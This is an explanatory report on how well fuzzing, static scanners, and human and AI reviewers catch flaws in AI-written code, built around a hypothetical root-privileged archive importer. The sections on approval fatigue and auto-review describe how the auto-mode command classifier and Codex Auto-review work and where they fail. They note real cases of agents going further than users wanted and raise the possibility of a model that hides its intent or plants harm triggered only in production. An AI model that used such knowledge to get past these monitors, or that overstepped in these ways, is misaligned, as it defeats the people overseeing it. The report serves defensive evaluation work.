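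A long fuzzing run without a crash is stronger evidence than a few unit tests, but serious flaws have survived years of fuzzing. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in the media library GStreamer in December 2024, after seven years of fuzzing in OSS-Fuzz. The fuzzers had reached only about 19% of the library's code. Coverage of the PDF library Poppler, also in OSS-Fuzz, was higher, at 60%, but the document viewer also relied on a separate library that nobody had fuzzed and that had a critical flaw.

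High test coverage does not show that code is safe, because a line can run many times without triggering its flaw. In an illustrative example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a function 1,910 times and missed a division by zero that occurs only when one field equals 4,312. In a real case, PiunikaWeb (2026), relaying an account by Anthropic, reports that the video library FFmpeg had a vulnerability for 16 years in a line that automated tools had run five million times. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, eventually found it. Other flaws appear only with an input of several gigabytes or after many hours of running, and fuzzers are usually not set up to test either condition.

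Researchers have tried to estimate what remains. Böhme proposed in *STADS* (2018) that testers could treat fuzzing like an ecologist's survey, in which the rate of new species gives a clue to how many are still unseen. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define residual risk, *r*, as the probability that the next input triggers a bug when no earlier input has. Nobody can measure it directly without knowing which inputs trigger the unknown bugs, but it has upper limits:

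r ≤ m ≤ U

Here *m* is the probability that the next input reaches something new, such as a part of the code that no earlier input reached, and *U* is the expected number of new parts. The usual method estimates *U* by counting the parts that exactly one input has reached and dividing by the number of inputs. The reasoning is that if many parts have been reached only once, others have probably not been reached at all.

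Lee and Böhme use an imaginary program to show how this estimate can fail. After 99 inputs, four parts of the program have each been reached by only one input, so the estimate is about 0.04. The hundredth input enters a long, rarely used branch and raises the count to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, which is useless as a limit on a probability because no probability can exceed 1. Their alternative counts the inputs that reached at least one such part. There are three, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, the new method's typical error was one-fifth that of the old one.

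Even a small estimate can be falsely reassuring. In an example from *STADS*, the estimated chance of a new discovery after 100 hours was about 2 in 100 million per input. At that rate, a fuzzer that runs a thousand inputs a second would discover something new about every 14 hours, though most discoveries are not vulnerabilities. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) also point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs become more likely to find a given error as they run, so their past results are not a simple random sample.

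More importantly for a privileged program, the estimate describes inputs that the fuzzer generates, while an attacker can design an input specifically to exploit a flaw. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) acknowledges that such estimates cover only flaws that the fuzzer can both reach and recognise. The importer's flaw may not be one of them. A hostile archive can run exactly the same lines as an ordinary one, so it reaches no new code, and without a special detector the fuzzer would not recognise the stray file as a fault. The estimated risk could therefore fall almost to zero while the flaw remained.

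Some researchers doubt that fuzzing supports any conclusion about the number of remaining flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) says it is unclear what to believe after 300 hours of fuzzing without a finding. Ecologists can estimate a fish population by catching fish twice and counting the repeats, but the paper argues that this method does not carry over to vulnerabilities, partly because it can be hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same one. This is compatible with Lee and Böhme's work, which estimates the chance that the next input finds a bug, not the number of bugs left.

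### The case for hidden security tests

Much of the evidence that passing tests can mislead comes from better tests. Hidden security tests showed that most of the working programs in LSCBench were insecure, and held-out tests showed that the supposed compiler was a table. Testing the importer with a hostile archive would probably reveal its flaw within minutes, and few other methods give such a clear answer with so little effort.

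Security tests are most convincing when someone other than the coding agent wrote them, the agent has not seen them, and they attack the running program on a disposable machine with the privileges it will have in use. They lose some of their value once the agent learns why its code failed, because it may then fix the general problem or only block the specific input used in the test. The owner needs a new attack to tell which it did.

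Independent tests can also be wrong. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious problems in their tests or descriptions. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they could reject correct code. Tests that accept faulty code are more dangerous for a decision about access. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, for 9.4% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, the main problem human reviewers chose most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. A security test for the importer can fairly easily avoid rejecting correct code, because it needs to check only where files end up, not how the code is organised.

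Even good hidden tests offer little protection against code written to do harm, because it may do damage only when it detects that it is on the live server. Commands that an agent writes and runs during a task usually aren't tested at all.

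## What do automated code scanners find, and what do they miss?

A test shows how the document importer handles one input. A scanner inspects the code without running it, so it can cover lines that no test reaches, and it is practical to run on every change. Scanners have rules for path traversal, the type of flaw in the importer. Other flaws have no code pattern that a rule could match, and some of them would be serious in a program with root privileges.

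### Three ways to inspect code

The simplest scanners use rules that describe patterns of suspicious code, such as a call that runs a user's text as a program, and report every match. *SPLASH* (2026) describes such tools as fast, consistent and good at flagging dangerous code that is present, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for them to match.

A second method, taint tracking, follows untrusted data through the program. A rule lists the sources, where such data enters, and the sinks, the operations it must not reach unchecked. The scanner traces each value from source to sink and reports any route without a step that makes the data safe. CodeQL does this by turning the program into a database and running queries on it.

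The third method uses a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions. The tool writes down the conditions for a bad state and asks the solver whether any input meets them. For example, a C program that needs room for *n* four-byte numbers requests 4*n* bytes of memory. If the machine calculates sizes with 32 bits, results of 2³² or more wrap around and start again from zero. The tool can then ask whether some *n* satisfies:

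4n mod 2³² < n

One answer is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, because 4*n* is then 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program allocates space for one number and then writes more than a billion. An input like this, which shows that the bad state is reachable, is called a witness.

### Following the importer's file path

In the importer, the source is each file name in the archive, because the archive's creator chose it. The code joins this name to the import directory's path and passes the result to the file-write operation, which is the sink. A taint rule traces the name from source to sink and reports the flow unless the code checks the final path before writing.

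CodeQL has rules for this flaw, but they don't always run. GitHub's *Arbitrary file access during archive extraction ("Zip Slip")* describes the C# rule, which is in CodeQL's code-scanning set. GitHub's *Arbitrary file write during tarfile extraction* describes a Python rule, which is only in two larger sets. The owner of a Python importer who ran only the code-scanning set could get a clean result because the scanner never applied the rule.

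A related attack uses a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Extracting the archive first creates a link that leads out of the import directory, then writes a file through it. CodeQL has a separate rule for this in the Go language, described in GitHub's *Arbitrary file write extracting an archive containing symbolic links*.

Even with the right rule, a scanner may be unable to determine whether a check is good enough. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of an application that checks a web address against an approved list, decodes it, and then sends the user there. A scanner can confirm that the check exists, but confirming that the decoded address would still pass is much harder. An importer that checked a file name before decoding it could have the same flaw.

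### Why no scanner is always right

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a limit that no improvement in scanners can remove. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way when run, unless all programs behave that way or none do.

To see why, suppose that a perfect scanner could tell whether any program ever writes outside its own directory. For any program P, we could build a new one that first simulates P without touching any real files, then writes one file outside the directory. The new program breaks the rule only if P finishes. The scanner could therefore tell us whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

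Every scanner must sometimes miss a flaw, raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer, and its designers can choose which of these failures to make more likely. Many individual programs are still easy to judge, and the importer is probably one of them.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) compared several tools on 1,572 artificial Java test cases, about half of them vulnerable. CodeQL detected practically all the vulnerable cases but also flagged 51% of the safe ones. IRIS, which uses a language model to filter CodeQL's results, cut the false alarm rate to 20% but detected only 64% of the vulnerable cases. RepoAudit flagged just 4% of the safe cases but found only 23% of the vulnerable ones.

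Tuning a scanner's rules can remove some false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) examined 500 false alarms and refined the rules to exclude recurring causes, which removed 81.8% of them. Because the refinements were based on those same 500 alarms, they would probably remove a smaller share of other false alarms.

Results on real projects are less encouraging. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran versions of CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired cases from C and C++ projects. They counted warnings in the files that each repair had changed. If the scanners had recognised the flaws, the vulnerable versions should have received more warnings. The chance that a random vulnerable case had more warnings than a random repaired one, with ties counted as half, was between 49.5% and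 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Newer CodeQL releases flagged more vulnerable cases, but also more repaired ones. The number of warnings was therefore almost useless for telling whether the known flaw was present, though individual warnings may still have been useful, since some of those on repaired code may have been about other real flaws.

### *Broken by Default*: flaws established by a solver

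In *Broken by Default* (April 2026), Blain and Noiseux used a solver to check 3,500 AI-generated programs for flaws that ordinary scanners miss. Seven models wrote the programs from 500 security-sensitive but otherwise ordinary requests, such as one for a C function that reads *n* integers and returns them as an array. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the strongest available at the time.

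The tool COBALT first searches for suspicious code, such as a memory request with no check on its size. It then translates the possible flaw into a formula and passes it to the solver Z3. If Z3 finds values that satisfy the formula, called a witness, COBALT classifies the flaw as proven. Otherwise, it may still report the suspicious pattern.

COBALT found at least one flaw in 55.8% of the programs. The rate was 87% for requests involving integer arithmetic and 25% for those involving cryptography. Z3 supplied witnesses for 1,055 findings. Blain and Noiseux also tried to trigger seven selected flaws in running code and succeeded with six. Python 3.12 raised an error that blocked the seventh attempt, which targeted a Zip Slip flaw in a program by GPT-4o.

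In a comparison with COBALT on an earlier set of 250 programs, six ordinary tools, including CodeQL and Semgrep, together flagged only two of the 90 programs with solver-proven flaws. Both warnings were about a different problem, a risky text-copying function in the same code. Even if those two warnings count as detections, the tools missed 97.8% of the proven flaws.

That figure needs some caution because Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT, and a comparison limited to flaws that COBALT found cannot reveal any that it missed. A witness also does not by itself prove that an attacker can trigger the flaw in practice. Their published formula for memory sizes assumes 32-bit arithmetic, but a typical 64-bit server would calculate the size in the earlier example with 64 bits, so the result would not wrap around for that value of *n*. An attacker must also be able to supply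 the value. The experiment is still good evidence that ordinary scanners rarely look for this kind of arithmetic error.

Blain and Noiseux then returned 89 of the 90 programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o recognised 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its programs. As in the ETH Zurich study of coding agents, every program was flawed, so the test could not measure false alarms. Telling the models to write secure code in the first place helped little, lowering the average share of flawed programs from 64.8% to 60.8%.

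### *The Illusion of Safety*: one set of programs, several checks

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different kinds of checks agree, using 8,918 C++ programs written for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the other 1,695.

The researchers ran each program on the task's public tests where they existed, first normally and then with sanitizers for memory and arithmetic errors. They also used two ordinary scanners, Cppcheck and clang-tidy, and a solver-based tool, ESBMC. ESBMC checks whether any input can lead to an error, but it follows each loop for only a fixed number of repetitions, ten in this study.

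| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | 38.3% | 45.1% |
| clang-tidy | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Sanitizers (programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC (programs it could decide) | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The AI programs triggered sanitizers 3.6 times as often as the human programs, though an owner who relied on the ordinary scanners would have concluded that the AI code was at least as safe. After adjusting for the task and the share of tests passed, Mahmud and colleagues estimated that AI authorship roughly doubled the odds of a sanitizer error. Most of Cppcheck's warnings concerned code quality, and longer programs received more of them.

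The sanitizers and ESBMC mostly flagged different programs. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, both flagged 120, the sanitizers alone flagged 537, and ESBMC alone flagged 1,160. Of the 537 that only the sanitizers flagged, ESBMC reached no verdict on 438 and passed the other 99.

Both methods found integer overflow, where a number becomes too large or too small for its storage, more often than any other error, but each caught cases that the other missed. In one program, ESBMC found that subtracting 1 from the smallest possible integer would cause an overflow. The sanitizers missed this because no test used that number. In another, a counter overflowed after more than two billion repetitions of a loop. The sanitizers caught this on three of eight tests, while ESBMC stopped after ten repetitions and reported no error.

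Many of ESBMC's findings depend on inputs that the contest rules exclude, so they are weak evidence of flaws in contest programs, but an attacker could send such inputs to a privileged program. A more serious limitation is that ESBMC reached a verdict on only 39.9% of the programs. At first it could not parse 89.9% of the human-written ones, mainly because of a single line that contest programmers often include, and the researchers had to edit the code to reduce that share to 21.5%. The models were also of moderate size, so the results may not apply to the strongest coding agents.

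### Rules that only the owner knows

Scanners do worst on flaws that depend on an unstated policy. Duarte and colleagues give the example of a web page that requires a login but then returns any invoice whose number the user supplies, without checking whether it belongs to that user. The code is correct if the company treats invoices as shared documents, but if they are private, it exposes every customer's invoices.

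Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep found any of 30 publicly disclosed flaws of this general kind in 25 real applications. Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings on the vulnerable versions, but none identified a disclosed flaw. An AI system that inferred each application's policy from its code found 19 of the flaws, though a second AI model confirmed only about half of its reports.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes similar difficulty detecting flaws that depend on which text is secret or whether a list of forbidden items is complete. Code with these flaws looks the same as correct code until someone specifies what was intended.

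The importer's path traversal flaw is also a missing check, but a general rule can cover it because almost no application should extract an archive's files outside the intended directory. If the importer also assigned each file to the user named in the archive, instead of the user who uploaded it, it could use its root rights to give one customer's files to another. A standard scanner would have no rule against this, because only the company's own policy makes it wrong.

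### What a clean scan is worth

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), human reviewers checked 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, each for one expected weakness, and found it in 39%. CodeQL detected 34% of the vulnerable samples, and Semgrep detected 54%. The paper's figures imply that about 32% of the samples CodeQL passed were vulnerable, as were about 30% of those Semgrep passed. A clean scan therefore lowered the probability of the expected weakness by less than ten percentage points.

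*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) tested whether code that had passed a scan could still be exploited. Of 1,355 Python samples, 654 produced no warnings from Semgrep or the Python scanner Bandit. An AI model looked for possible flaws in those 654 and successfully exploited 83 of the files, or 12.7%. The confirmed flaws included six cases of missing authorization, a category that neither scanner had flagged in any of the samples. The 12.7% may be too low, because the model tried to exploit only the possible flaws it had found. But most of the successes came from a collection of deliberately risky code, so the rate could be lower for ordinary programs.

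A clean result can also mean that the scanner did not read all the code. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 79% of Semgrep's runs had parsing errors or timeouts, yet every run reported success. The importer's owner should check the log for such errors and confirm that the archive rule was active. If there were no errors and the rule was active, a clean scan is reasonable evidence against the ordinary form of Zip Slip, but it is almost no evidence that files go to the right users.

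The evidence is even weaker if the coding agent has already used the scanner's warnings to revise its code. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, four Claude models repaired their own programs, with and without warnings from CodeQL and Bandit. The number of warnings fell by an average of 57% when the models were given the warnings and 42% when they were not. The study measured the results with the same two scanners, so some of the extra improvement may have come from changes that removed warnings without making the code safer. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced at least one new type of warning, so the owner needs to scan the final version again, preferably with a tool whose warnings the agent has not seen.

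## How well do people and AI reviewers catch unsafe code?

Standard scanners have no rule against a document importer that gives one customer's files to another, but a reviewer who knows the company's policy might notice the problem. People and AI models review AI-written work at two points. The first is before anyone merges a change, when a reviewer can read the code, look up how the rest of the project works and ask questions, for hours if necessary. The second is when a coding agent asks permission to run a command, and the reviewer usually has only the text of the command and a few seconds. The importer's code would be reviewed as a change, but the command that installs it as root on the server might appear only in a permission prompt.

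### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. This high rate does not by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they do object when they stop to read.

People who answer dozens or hundreds of similar prompts a day tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A tool should therefore not treat them as evidence that the user wants it to approve similar requests automatically.

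By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had avoided some prompts by writing a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every program in Python or another scripting language, which in practice allows almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff did the same with its agent, Codex (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

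Even an attentive person may not have enough information to decide whether a command is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect was hard to judge. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

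Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and see more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without a close look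 more often than other developers did.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of what a change adds and removes) were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without reading them. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### The same dangerous commands, judged by people and by a classifier

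Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research firm and who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, a second AI model that serves as the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode.

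The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, raising the detection rate by about half a percentage point over the classifier alone.

People also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but it can't explain why people blocked so few dangerous commands early in a session.

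The test conditions may have made people look worse at catching unsafe commands than they are. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own data at risk, and an engineer logged in to a live server might read more carefully. On the other hand, the commands were more clearly dangerous than many harmful commands in real work, which may have made them easier to catch. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers run its agent for longer without interruption. Still, these concerns can't easily explain away a gap of 75 percentage points.

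### How the classifier decides

Auto mode sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project to the classifier, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them. Reading and searching files needs no approval, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can inspect those edits later in version history.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposes to take. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the output of earlier commands, where an attacker's planted instructions would usually be. The classifier may therefore lack relevant facts. Anthropic has since supplied some of these directly, such as whether a command would discard work not yet saved to the project's history.

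The classifier then compares the action with a list of more than twenty kinds of dangerous action, including mass deletion, turning off logs and deploying to production. If the action matches, the classifier checks for an exception and for the user's authorisation. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The classifier is instructed to judge a command by what it would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script.

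The review has two stages. A fast check gives a yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about the case. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast check wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the slower check cut that to 0.4%.

The second stage also lets some dangerous actions through. An early version of the whole system missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Usually the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, but they complement the tester study because they came from real work and their danger was often less obvious.

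After a block, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person to approve each action. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code stops instead.

Because project files are exempt, an agent could write the whole document importer, including the path traversal flaw, without the classifier examining any of it. If the company later deployed the importer as root, the review of the change would be the last chance to notice the flaw.

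OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, covers a narrower set of actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, and a separate agent reviews only requests to act outside it. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In a test on artificial cases of overeager behaviour, it refused 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intent, which could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

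### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session on the company's 0-to-10 severity scale and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm of level 7 or above (deleting production data, for example) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

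This is weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The grading model may have made mistakes, and the company that sells the product published the result. But the difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result, and it held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

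Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The human detection rate was 13.6%, but the testers were working through a stream of prompts. A person who sets time aside to examine one important command may do much better, though the experiment did not measure this. Testers had a detection rate of 17% early in a session, which suggests that being rested is not enough and that a reviewer also needs to see what the command would change. A company can also run the command in a sandbox, so the decision depends less on anyone's attention.

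### How people review changes written by agents

People appear to take more care over changes than over commands, at least when a change is openly about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests that five coding agents submitted to public projects between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. It identified 1,293 whose main purpose was to prevent or fix a security problem. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The security pull requests also drew more than twice as many comments, and their median time to close was 3.9 hours, compared with about seven minutes for the others.

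Size explains much of the difference. Among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, maintainers merged security changes about as often as other changes. A gap remained only among those with long descriptions, where maintainers merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of other changes. Maintainers merged 79.2% of security changes by human authors in the same projects, but the researchers did not adjust that comparison for size.

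These figures measure acceptance and delay, not how many flaws the reviewers caught, and METR's study has the same limitation. The seven-minute median is still a concern because that is little time to trace a file name through an unfamiliar program, although some reviewers may have checked the work before the agent submitted it. A pull request that adds a document importer would count as a feature, a type of change that maintainers often closed within minutes.

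In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers said they had difficulty reviewing agents' code when changes were large or spanned several files, and 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce.

Overconfidence may make this worse. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues in which developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Assistants then only suggested code for a person to accept or edit, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. It is still a reason not to treat the confidence of the developer who requested the importer as evidence that it is secure.

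### Airbnb's test on its own vulnerabilities

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who work at Airbnb, measured how many real vulnerabilities AI reviewers find. They used flaws that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed after reports from outside researchers, hired security testers and its own engineers. These included mistakes in using Airbnb's internal systems, whereas public benchmarks mostly contain well-known kinds of flaw.

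The method relies on the fact that a confirmed vulnerability must be in the code just before its fix and gone just after. For 49 vulnerabilities, an AI model checked that it could detect the described flaw in the earlier version but not in the later one. The reviewing agent then searched the earlier version. The researchers also traced 40 vulnerabilities to the pull requests that had introduced them, and one researcher confirmed each match by hand. The agent reviewed each of these pull requests as if it were still open.

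The reviewing agent never saw the vulnerability report. Another model compared the agent's findings with the report and decided whether acting on them would have largely removed the vulnerability.

| Reviewer | Flaws found from the pull request | Flaws found in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 40 (42–72%) | 33 of 49 (53–79%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 40 (18–45%) | 34 of 49 (56–81%) |
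| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (9–32%) | 22 of 49 (32–59%) |

The best detection rates were 57% from the pull request and 69% in the repository. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit the results reasonably well. They are wide because the samples are small. Of the comparisons between models, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. All these results come from a single run, after another model had used the same cases to revise the reviewers' instructions. The revision made little difference, though Sonnet 4.6 found one more flaw in the repository before the revision than after it.

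For pull requests, the instructions told the agent to report only newly introduced flaws and to stay silent when unsure, so the two columns do not show that whole repositories are easier to review. Opus 4.7 often stopped early. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, it opened no files and reported nothing, mostly because the change looked small and harmless. When the instructions required a thorough search of the repository, its detection rate more than doubled. An owner who relies on an AI reviewer should therefore check what it examined as well as its verdict.

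The models also missed different things. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 reported that some code bypassed a permission check but described it only as unconventional. GPT-5.5 reported that the same code let anyone trigger a privileged operation without logging in. In three other cases, GPT-5.5 read a file containing an unsafe text parser and reported nothing, although Sonnet 4.6 found that flaw reliably. Kimi-K3 had made the same general mistake in its import service. All three models tended to miss errors in business rules, known flaws in outside packages, and fields that only the company knew to be confidential.

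The study did not measure false alarms, which would have been difficult because a finding that matched no report might have been a real flaw that nobody had discovered. GPT-5.5 judged the findings and may have favoured its own. The results come from one company's code and from models that their developers have since replaced.

Even with these limits, the results allow a rough estimate of how much a clean AI review lowers the risk. Suppose the importer starts with a 74% chance of being vulnerable, the rate among working programs on LSCBench's path-traversal tasks. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 57% of such flaws and never flags secure code. After a clean review, the importer would still have about a 55% chance of being vulnerable. The reviewer could well catch more than 57% of familiar flaws like path traversal, which would bring the remaining risk below 55%.

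### Choosing how much a reviewer reports

Some AI reviewers miss flaws partly because their developers chose to limit false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe this choice for OpenAI's automatic code reviewer. They wanted the reviewer to raise an issue only if the expected benefit was worth the trouble, which in simplified notation is:

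V = p·B − C − (1 − p)·F

Here *p* is the probability that the issue is real, *B* is what fixing it would save, *C* is the effort a person spends checking it, and *F* is the harm done by a false alarm, including lost trust in the reviewer. The OpenAI team accepted a somewhat lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time.

Catching a real flaw matters much more when a program has root rights, because the company could lose control of the whole machine. Even an unlikely finding is then worth a few minutes of someone's time, and developers can instruct the AI reviewer to report more findings. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the whole repository and could run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

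### Does the reviewer share the author's blind spots?

If the same AI model writes and reviews the importer, it may overlook the flaw for the same reason it introduced it. However, the models that Blain and Noiseux tested recognised most of their own flawed programs when asked for a security review. Several experiments have compared a model's reviews of its own work with reviews by another model, mostly on ordinary errors rather than vulnerabilities.

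In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 programming-contest tasks. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, which it could rewrite but not run.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

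The percentages are the shares of programs that passed hidden tests. GPT-5.5's programs improved slightly more when a different reviewer checked them than when GPT-5.5 did. Claude's programs got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, because it repaired three faulty programs but broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence. This is also a good reason to have reviewers report problems without changing the code, or at least to repeat every test after they change it.

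How readily a reviewer objects can also distort the comparison. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used a small Claude model to write short programs and collected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Another company's model, reading each program eight times, blocked 30% of the faulty programs and 16% of the correct ones. A stronger Claude model blocked about 4% of the faulty programs and 3% of the correct ones. But when Dong counted every finding, including those the reviewer considered too minor to block, the stronger Claude model flagged 59% of the faulty programs and the other company's model flagged 35%. The Claude model also raised more false alarms on this count. Much of its apparent failure to notice faults was therefore reluctance to block.

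Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how far two reviewers' findings overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. On the code modules alone, Claude scored slightly better than GPT-5.4 when false alarms also counted. The experiment was small, and Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the models' original output.

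Song's figures do show why an owner should not treat two reviewers as independent. If one finds a share *a* of the errors and the other finds a share *b*, and their misses are unrelated, together they should find:

a + b − ab

In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors (37.3%) and GPT-5.4 found 64 (42.7%). If their misses were independent, they would have found about 64% between them, but they found 56.7% because some errors were hard for both. Similarly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, mainly with multiple-choice questions, that models tend to make the same mistakes. The tendency was stronger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so replacing both reviewers with better ones may not make their misses less alike.

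OpenAI has some evidence from real projects in which the same underlying model writes code as Codex and reviews it. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written ones. The reviewer also found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. This could be because the model misses the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it, or because the bugs in Codex's code are harder for any reviewer to find. Trębacz and colleagues, who reported these results, conclude that the reviewer is still about as effective on Codex's code as on human-written code.

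A second review of the importer by a capable model from another developer will probably find some flaws that the first one missed. Two reviewers that each miss 43% of flaws would both miss 18% if their misses were unrelated, but the measured overlap suggests that the true figure would be higher, so the owner can't rely on multiplying the two miss rates when both reviews find nothing. Both models are likely to miss violations of an unwritten policy, such as whose files the importer may assign to whom. A person who knows that policy can add it to the instructions before the review starts.

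## What can be proved about a program before it runs?

Even after a clean scan and two clean reviews, the document importer might write a file where it shouldn't. Formal verification could settle whether any possible archive would make it do so, by producing a proof that a computer can check. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because a verifier can stop without an answer on some programs, and a person or an AI model can then supply the missing part of the proof.

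### Specification, program, proof and checker

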